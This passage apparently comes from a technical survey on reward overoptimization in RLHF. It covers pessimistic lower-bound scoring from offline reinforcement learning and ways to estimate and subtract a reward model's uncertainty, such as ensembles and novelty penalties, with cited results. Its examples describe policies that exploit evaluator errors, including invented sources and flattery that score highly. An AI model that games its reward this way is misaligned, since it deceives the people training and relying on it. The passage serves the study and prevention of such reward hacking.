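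A rule for uncertain cases therefore has to depend on more than whether the output is probably bad. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs for a hard prompt are good. The grader correctly accepts 4 good outputs and correctly rejects 78 bad ones, but is unsure about the remaining 6 good and 12 bad. Although two thirds of the unsure cases are bad, rejecting them all would block 6 of the 10 good outputs along with 12 of the 90 bad ones. $J$ would be 0.40, compared with 0.87 if the grader accepted them all, and the share of groups of eight with no accepted output would be 72% instead of 14%. If the errors are random, accepting the unsure cases pushes the policy towards good outputs about 1.8 times as strongly per update as rejecting them.

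The calculation changes if the 12 bad outputs share a feature that the policy could add to any answer. Training would then make such outputs much more common, so their present share would no longer measure the risk. Rejecting when unsure is then right, provided that the policy can give correct answers without the feature and the grader still accepts enough of them to reinforce. But rejecting when unsure hinders learning if the grader is unsure about most of the few correct answers to hard prompts, or about a whole type of task, because training then can't reinforce the correct answers it rejects.

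## Choosing by a lower bound instead of a best estimate

An evaluator that gives numerical scores can lower an output's score further the less evidence supports it, whereas a yes-or-no grader can only accept or reject an uncertain output. *Pessimism* means ranking options by a lower bound on their value instead of the best estimate. Most of its theory comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions.

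### Learning without new feedback

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the possible uses of offline reinforcement learning. Suppose a hospital has records of which treatments its doctors chose and how the patients fared. Experimenting on patients could harm them, so an algorithm has to learn from the records. It may then favour a treatment that only four patients received, all of whom happened to recover. If the algorithm could collect more data, it would try the treatment more often, observe worse results and lower its estimate, but with a fixed dataset the mistake remains.

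A policy trained against a frozen reward model has the same problem. It can generate any number of new outputs and get a score for each, but every score comes from the same preference data. More sampling therefore adds no information about the true reward, but it gives the optimizer more chances to find an overrated output.

When feedback continues, the usual advice is to favor uncertain options. Many algorithms add a bonus to them, because trying them soon reveals whether they are any good. The offline method in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) subtracts the same quantity instead.

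### Why overrating drops out

Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $L(\pi)$ a score computed from the data. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the one with the highest score. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, split the loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ into three terms:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}}+\underbrace{L(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)}_{\text{difference in score}}+\underbrace{L(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating of the chosen policy}}$$

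This holds for any score, because the added terms cancel. The difference in score is never positive, since $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. If $L$ is a valid lower bound, meaning that $L(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for every policy, the overrating term is never positive either. That leaves

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the score underrates the best policy. Errors on bad policies do not affect this bound, however large they are. If $L$ were a best estimate, the bound would also include the amount by which the score overrates the chosen policy, and selection would tend to make that amount large.

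Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a related bound for any objective and any proxy. The underrating part of the bound is small if the proxy does not underrate at least one good option by much. The overrating part is small only if the proxy does not overrate any option by much. They illustrate this with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. One action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of trials on average and appears 10,000 times in the data. The other 999 do so in 1% of trials on average and appear once each. At least one of these bad actions will almost certainly have given a reward of 1 on its only trial, so its average is perfect, while the good action's average will almost certainly be below 1. A rule that picks the highest average therefore almost always picks a bad action, despite abundant data on the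 good one.

A policy can still profit from some errors when answers are scored by a lower bound. Suppose an honest answer has a true reward of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.3, while a cheat has a true reward of 0.4 and a lower bound of 0.35. The evaluator overrates neither, yet switching to the cheat raises the score by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. This is consistent with the inequality because the evaluator underrates the honest answer by 0.6. Lower-bound scoring therefore limits how much true reward an error can take away, but the limit is tight only if the evaluator scores good behaviour accurately.

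The penalty also has to be larger where the evidence is weaker. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting a large constant from every estimate gives a valid lower bound but achieves nothing, because it underrates the best policy by that much more. This is the same constant shift that earlier left every ranking and every GRPO advantage unchanged.

### A three-option example

For options with separate observations, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use an interval around each average with half-width

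$$b=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations of that option, $k$ is the number of options and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The true averages lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in each observation has tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's. The formula includes $k$ because the lower bounds have to hold for all the options at once. With $k=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, all three lower bounds hold with at least 95% probability.

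| Option | Observations | Average score | Half-width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| B | 4 | 0.95 | 1.43 | −0.48 |
| C | 100 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The *greedy* rule, which picks the highest average, chooses B. The lower-bound rule chooses A, because B has only four observations and its interval includes every possible value from 0 to 1.

Suppose A is really worth 0.70 and B only 0.30, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. If we ignore C, B's average would exceed A's in about 21% of datasets of this size, and the greedy rule would then lose 0.40. B's lower bound would exceed A's in only about 0.04% of datasets.

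We can also bound the lower-bound rule's loss before seeing the averages. Let $b$ be the best option's half-width. The best option's average may fall short of its true value by up to $b$, and the rule then subtracts another $b$, so the rule loses at most $2b$. This bound is 0.29 if A is the best option and 2.86 if B is. The second bound is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

### Pessimism over several steps

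When a policy acts in several steps, a wrong estimate at a late step also distorts the value of every earlier action that leads there. Jin and colleagues deal with this through *pessimistic value iteration*. A task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. For each state $x$ and action $a$, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
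2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(x,a)$ for uncertainty.
3. Clip the result to the range of rewards that the remaining steps could produce.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value when handling step $h-1$.

An uncertain action near the end thus lowers the value of the whole route to it. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step. Jin and colleagues prove that, with the same probability, the loss is at most

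$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. As in the three-option example, the factor of 2 arises because the estimate may already be too low before the algorithm subtracts the penalty.

Jin and colleagues attribute the loss to two sources, apart from any failure to maximize the estimated values. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the error along the best policy's path, which arises because the dataset contains limited information about that path. *Spurious correlation* arises because the algorithm uses the same data to estimate values and to choose a policy, so it tends to choose a policy whose value it has overestimated.

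Spurious correlation is the optimizer's curse, and uneven data make it worse. Suppose every action has a true value of 0 and each observation has noise with standard deviation 1. The estimate for an action observed once is typically off by 1, and the estimate for an action observed 100 times is typically off by 0.1, so the highest estimate will usually belong to an action with few observations. Pessimism removes the loss from spurious correlation but leaves the intrinsic uncertainty.

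For *linear* problems, Jin and colleagues give an explicit penalty. Each state and action has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,a)$, and both the expected rewards and the probabilities of the next states are linear in those features. The penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(x,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,$$

where $\phi$ is short for $\phi(x,a)$, and the sum runs over the feature vectors $\phi_\tau$ of the examples recorded at step $h$. If every state and action has a feature of its own, the penalty becomes $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. This shrinks with more data in almost the same way as the half-width in the three-option example. With shared features, a pair that never appears in the data can still have a small penalty if its features are common in other pairs.

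Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the summed square-root terms along the best policy's path. The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration matches this limit except for the multiplier $\beta$, which is proportional to $dH$ times a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 features and 10 steps, $dH$ is 10,000, so the theorem shows how the loss shrinks with more data but gives no useful numerical guarantee for a large model.

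### Learning the reward from comparisons

The results so far assume that the dataset records rewards, but reward models learn from comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend the analysis to comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choices and that the true reward is linear in the features $\phi$, so $r(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, these features could be the inputs to the network's last layer.

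Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the model's parameters. Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy based on $\hat\theta$ can fail however much data there is. They construct a problem with four actions where the policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every dataset size $n$ above one. On the same problem, a pessimistic version of the policy has a loss that, with high probability, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

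A simpler case shows how extra data can fail to help. Suppose annotators compare A with B thousands of times but compare C with A only once. A is the best option, and C's true reward is 1 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood raises C's estimated reward as far above A's as the model's limits allow, because C appears in no other comparison. The greedy policy then chooses C. Over both possible results of that comparison, the policy's expected loss is at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce it.

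The pessimistic method starts from the same $\hat\theta$ but keeps every $\theta$ close enough to it to be plausible given the data. It scores a policy by the lowest average reward that any of these parameters would give it:

$$L(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\Big\|_2 .$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs, $f$ sets the width of the plausible region, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the two outputs in each pair differed. If the pairs in the data rarely differed in some feature, a policy that relies on that feature gets a large penalty.

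The vector $v$ is a baseline, which the method needs because comparisons only give information about differences. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two outputs whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information about the second feature but not the first, which they share. Even after a million comparisons, the uncertainty about either output's absolute reward is therefore unlimited, while the uncertainty about the gap between their rewards is small. Setting $v$ to one output's features makes the method penalize only uncertainty about the gap. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. A lower bound for a reward model should therefore apply to the difference between an output and a familiar reference output.

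Comparisons also give little information about the size of large gaps. If one output is far better than another, annotators will almost always choose it, whether the gap is large or very large. The width $f$ in Zhu and colleagues' theorem reflects this, because it includes a factor that grows with the range of possible rewards. The factor is about 5 if rewards run from −1 to 1 and about 150 if they run from −5 to 5.

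The theorem assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not work directly with a neural reward model and suggest approximations from offline reinforcement learning, including Conservative Q-Learning, which trains the value estimates themselves to be low. They also see their analysis as justifying penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point, where the data are better.

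### When another rule does better

Pessimism is not the best rule in every case, or even the only one with a good worst-case guarantee. Xiao and colleagues studied rules that score each option by its average plus $\alpha/\sqrt n$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an *optimistic* rule that favours uncertain options. They held the number of observations of each option fixed and asked how large the expected loss could be in the worst case. For every $\alpha$ between the full lower bound and the full upper bound, the answer is at most

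$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-observed option, and $\delta$ takes a small value that depends on $k$ and $n_{\min}$. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules are therefore all *minimax optimal* up to such factors, meaning that each has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss.

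The three-option example shows why the worst case does not distinguish these rules. The greedy and optimistic rules can lose by choosing B when it is bad, while the lower-bound rule loses by avoiding B when it is good. Suppose the true values are 0.95 for B and 0.70 for A. Again leaving C aside, the lower-bound rule wrongly chooses A in about 98% of datasets, for an expected loss of about 0.25. The greedy rule does so in about 31%, for an expected loss of about 0.08.

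Pessimism does well if the data contain many observations of at least one good option. Optimism does well if the data contain many observations of every option worse than some good one. The greedy rule's guarantee requires many observations of both a good option and every option worse than it. In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues confirmed that pessimism performs best when the data concentrate on one of the best options, and that optimism performs best when the data mostly omit the best ones.

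Pessimism's condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose half of the options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. Pessimism then has a better guarantee than optimism in at least half of cases with two options, and in at least 99.6% of cases with ten. In simulations of the actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100% as the number of options grew.

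Xiao and colleagues then proved that no rule can come close to the best achievable loss on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which it loses more than another minimax-optimal rule would, and the ratio between the two losses has no upper limit as the data grow.

Choosing between the rules therefore requires another criterion, and Xiao and colleagues propose one that favours pessimism. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, assuming we already know which option is best. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. A large loss counts less when the data contain little information about the best option than when they contain a lot. Jin and colleagues could call pessimism optimal because they similarly compare the loss with the uncertainty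 along the best policy's path.

Whether this criterion is right depends on what training is for. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have far more bad policies than good ones and too little data to evaluate most of them. An overrated policy is then likely to be bad. This seems to describe training a language model against a reward model fairly well, since possible outputs vastly outnumber comparisons and the reference policy already gives reasonable answers. It fits less well when developers want the policy to discover something better than anything in the data, such as a new kind of proof. Pessimism will then tend to reject the discovery along with the exploits.

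Buckman and colleagues' experiments show both outcomes. They trained neural networks on four simplified Atari games, using 500,000 recorded moves per dataset, and varied the recorded player's skill. The method without pessimism learned well from random play and badly from near-optimal play. The pessimistic method copied near-optimal play and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic method barely improved on copying the recorded player, even on datasets from which the method without pessimism learned to play almost perfectly. It may have been more cautious than the theory requires, because they had no practical way to compute a neural network's uncertainty and instead penalized any departure from the recorded player's behaviour.

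### What the data must cover

Coverage determines how useful the lower-bound inequality is. Jiang and Xie measure it by comparing how often a policy visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data. For a policy that writes a single answer, the measure becomes

$$C_\pi=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of outputs in the dataset. The error in estimating the policy's value grows in proportion to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$. If a policy produces some output five times as often as the dataset does, and no other ratio is higher, the evaluator needs about five times as much data for the same accuracy. If the policy produces an output that the dataset never contains, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

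Maximizing a best estimate requires *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the data represent every policy well, because any poorly covered policy could be overrated and chosen. Such coverage is often impossible. A task with four choices at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible paths if every sequence of choices leads to a different place. No dataset can represent all of them well, and for at least one path $C_\pi$ is a million or more. Pessimism requires only *single-policy coverage*, meaning that the data represent one good policy well.

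That policy does not have to be the best one. The chosen policy is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as every other policy's lower bound:

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi')\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi'.$$

In the three-option example, the lower-bound choice is worth at least 0.56 with 95% probability, even if B is the best option. For a language model, $\pi'$ could be the reference policy. If the preference data represent its outputs well, the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference policy, even if exploits exist elsewhere. But the guarantee is of little use on tasks that no policy with good coverage, including the reference policy, can solve. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when $C_\pi$ is infinite for the target policy, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

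Assumptions about features can relax this requirement. In a linear problem, the dataset need not contain a policy's exact outputs if it has enough variation in the features those outputs use. Text requires some assumption of this kind, because a policy will almost never reproduce an answer from the preference data word for word.

### When the lower bound is wrong

The lower bounds must also be valid. Searching over more options requires a larger half-width, but it grows slowly. With 400 observations per option, going from three options to a billion raises it from 0.14 to 0.34. The greater difficulty is that a language model's evaluator has no observations for most outputs and has to infer their value from similar ones.

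That inference depends on the model of the reward being right. Suppose the features describe an answer's style, length and apparent use of sources, but not whether the sources exist. If most answers in the data that appeared well sourced cited real papers, and annotators preferred them, the evaluator will assign such answers a high reward with little uncertainty. An answer with invented sources can have the same features and will then get the same high lower bound. More data of the same kind will narrow the interval around a value that is wrong for that answer. The lower bound also applies only to the reward that annotators' choices reflect, so if annotators consistently prefer flattery, the bound may be valid for their preferences but may not be valid for the answer's quality.

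Tasks with several steps need stronger conditions, such as *realizability* and *Bellman completeness*. Realizability means that the family of functions the algorithm can fit includes each policy's true value function. Bellman completeness means that working back one step from any function in the family gives another function in the family. Jiang and Xie describe a method whose lower bounds are valid if realizability holds for every policy, and which needs Bellman completeness only for the comparison policy. Developers cannot always satisfy Bellman completeness by choosing a more flexible family, because working back from each added function must also give a function in the family. Steier lists offline learning with a wrong model as a problem that theorists still understand poorly.

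If the lower bound is too high for the chosen policy, the overrating term returns:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\big]+\big[L(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The optimizer maximizes $L$, so it favours outputs whose lower bounds are too high, just as it favoured overrated outputs when it maximized the best estimate. If these outputs are rare, the bound may still look accurate on a random test set. A neural reward model has no exact formula for its uncertainty, so its lower bounds must be approximated, and the guarantee holds only if the approximations remain valid on the outputs that optimization finds.

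## Measuring a reward model's uncertainty and subtracting it

A reward model gives each output a single number, with no indication of whether its training data included similar outputs. To score outputs by a lower bound on reward, developers also need to estimate how wrong that number could be. They can train several reward models and compare their scores, measure how unusual the reward model's internal features are for an output, train the reward model to predict a range of rewards, or train a separate network to detect unfamiliar outputs.

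### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task with different random choices. These are usually the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data, both set by a random seed. Even these small differences affect the scores. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings, and they gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman.

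Suppose the members' scores for an output have mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining them:

- the mean, $\hat\mu$;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score that any member gives;
- the variance-penalized score, $\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

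The mean offers only partial protection. If one of five members overrates an output by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2. The worst-case rule ignores that member, and the variance penalty lowers the score because the members disagree.

The worst-case rule only makes sense if the members' scores share a zero point, which preference data do not determine. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, its score will usually be the minimum, so the ensemble will behave like that one model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues solve this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres every member's scores near zero.

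The main drawback is that developers have to train and store every member of the ensemble and run all of them on each output. Banerjee and Gopalan's ten models, with about 2 billion parameters each, take up around 90 GB.

### One formula for the subtraction

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat an output's reward $r$ as uncertain, with a distribution $p$ that could come from an ensemble or any other method. They then imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays for the change:

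$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this choice back in gives the *effective reward*

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

As $\beta$ grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive and the effective reward tends to the mean. As $\beta$ falls to zero, it tends to the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the worst-case rule. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the effective reward is exactly

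$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

With $\beta=1$, an output with mean 2.0 and variance 0.1 has an effective reward of $2.0-0.05=1.95$. Another with mean 2.5 and variance 4 has an effective reward of $2.5-2=0.5$, so the policy receives more reward for the first output even though its mean is lower.

These effective rewards are not lower bounds in the sense of the previous section, so the guarantee for lower-bound scoring doesn't apply to them. If the normal distributions are right, the first output's true reward has a 44% probability of being below 1.95, and the second's has a 16% probability of being below 0.5.

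Probability theory alone doesn't imply that uncertainty should lower the score either. Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward from a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, in which uncertainty raises the score. The uncertain output would then score 4.5 and the other 2.05. Subtracting makes sense here because a frozen evaluator gets no new feedback.

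The normal formula can also be a poor approximation. Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score an output at 3, and the other two detect a problem and score it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the normal formula gives a score far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five members and normally distributed scores, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

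Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to $\tau$, the weight on the KL divergence penalty in the reinforcement learning objective, so that developers have no extra number to tune. This looks hard to use in practice. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda=50$, but the $\lambda$ they report for reinforcement learning is 0.1. At $\lambda=50$, a variance of 0.1 would lower an output's score by 5 points, and that deduction would typically be off by 3.5. Hahami and colleagues allow $\beta$ and $\tau$ to differ, but they ran no experiments to show which values work.

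### Early tests on language models

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles by using open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

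The best-of-N experiments used proxies of 44 million parameters and sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward never fell with the worst-case or variance-penalized rule, but it did fall with the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the fall in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered gold reward. Adding a fourth model to an ensemble of three noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth helped little.

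Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between the ensemble's members during training with noisy labels. The variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the policy towards outputs that only some members overrated, and an ensemble can detect this kind of error.

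However, the set-up favoured ensembles, because random label flips make a reward model noisier without teaching it any particular bias, whereas real annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and made the ensemble members differ more. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs used different starting weights and different samples of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models built from different pretrained models with ensembles of five built from the same one.

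On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on the test pairs was therefore a poor guide to which outputs each model would select under optimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-N to select summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred them to summaries from the unoptimized policy. With the largest proxies, summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. The pessimistic rules gave similar results overall, though the minimum did somewhat worse than the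 others. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum performs poorly in small or correlated ensembles because it discards every score but one.

### Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model

Running several large models is expensive, so other methods extract an estimate of uncertainty from one. A reward model turns an output into a list of $d$ numbers, its last-layer features $e(x,y)$, and multiplies them by learned weights to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how well the training data cover those features:

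$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over every output in the preference data, and $b$ depends on the data and the desired confidence. This is the penalty for linear problems from the previous section, with a neural network supplying the features.

Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ once, and each output then needs about $d^2$ multiplications. For $d = 4{,}096$ features, that is about 17 million, far fewer than running another reward model would take. The formula's guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it assumes an infinitely wide network and its bound includes an unspecified constant error.

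The matrix $M$ adds up the features of individual outputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues' matrix uses the difference between the two outputs in each compared pair. A feature can therefore appear well covered in $M$ even if the two outputs in every pair have the same amount of it. The penalty would then be too small for a policy that changed how much of that feature its outputs contain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and a 7-billion-parameter model as the proxy. $U$ generally rose as training widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which needs a similar amount of memory, tracked the gap less well and did not rise steadily with it on the summarization task. Using five models instead of three did not help.

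They then trained policies on human preferences and subtracted the penalty from each output's reward. GPT-4 and human labellers together preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary PPO in 50% of comparisons and preferred PPO's in 30%. The summaries also beat those from the small ensemble, 64% to 26%. On a dialogue task, the margin over PPO was narrower, at 33.5% to 27%.

A variant called AdvPO did better still. It applies one penalty to the average features of the policy's outputs, measured relative to a set of reference answers. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each output separately, because it assumes the same wrong weights for all the outputs instead of different wrong weights for each. AdvPO's summaries beat those from the per-output penalty 67% to 30%. Much of the gain seems to come from the reference answers, since the full method beat a version without them 74%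 to 17%.

*Distributional reward models* output a distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Hahami and colleagues describe several designs. One places a probability distribution over the last layer's weights, which gives every output a normal distribution of rewards. Another, by Dorka (2024), learns the quantiles of the reward distribution and trains the policy on the lower ones, so each output is scored by a pessimistic estimate of its reward. Others subtract a multiple of the variance or use the effective-reward formula. Scoring takes a single pass through the model, plus an extra matrix multiplication for the last-layer design.

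Such a distribution can mix two kinds of uncertainty. The first is disagreement among annotators, who may split evenly over a joke no matter how much data is collected. The second comes from a lack of training data resembling the output, and more data would reduce it. A network that has learned to predict the first kind may still give a narrow range to an unfamiliar output. Hahami and colleagues also warn that the usual training data encourage miscalibration, because a pair on which 51% of annotators would agree receives the same label as one on which 99% would. They suggest keeping the degree of confidence in the label and scoring predictions against it.

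In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to remove irrelevant features by training the reward model to compress each output into a representation that keeps only what predicts preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to lie far from the reference policy's outputs in this representation. Miao and colleagues penalize the policy for that distance, scaled by how much the reference outputs vary in each direction. They also report the share of outputs so far away that a normal distribution would produce them less than 1% of the time. If that share rises well above 1% during training, developers can stop early.

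### Caution in best-of-N

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a method that reinforcement learning researchers had used to encourage exploration. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network. It predicts well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Exploration methods add that error to the reward, but Yu and colleagues subtract it and call their method *caution*.

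The fixed network consists of the reward model's own early layers, whose output is a feature vector $T(x,y)$. The predictor $P(x,y)$ trains on answers sampled from the policy, without any labels. The adjusted score is

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

and best-of-N picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

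| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty is therefore useful when the reward model is bad, but these two tests provide little evidence for combining the scores.

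Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model's layers with a randomly initialized fixed network, as in the original exploration method. The best accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ was then 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

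In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and subtracting the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer looked unfamiliar to the predictor because it ignored the required format. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from enforcing the format, which a simple check could do. A wrong answer in the usual format would look familiar, since the predictor's training data include the policy's ordinary mistakes.

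Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats plain best-of-N in a simplified setting. They represent answers as normally distributed vectors and assume that the true reward and the reward model's score are both linear functions of them. The reward model correctly scores the features that determine the true reward, but it also responds to irrelevant features absent from its training data. If the irrelevant part of the score varies as much as the relevant part, best-of-N achieves 71% of the highest available true reward for any $N$. With caution, the shortfall from the highest available reward stays below a fixed limit while that reward grows slowly with $N$, so the fraction lost tends to zero.

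In the model, true reward under plain best-of-N keeps rising with $N$, as it did with independent normal errors in the first section, whereas in the experiments it declined. Most importantly, the model assumes that the reward model makes no errors on familiar features. The experiments only selected among answers, so they do not show whether a policy trained against the penalty would learn to produce familiar-looking answers that the reward model overrates.

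### Errors that every member shares

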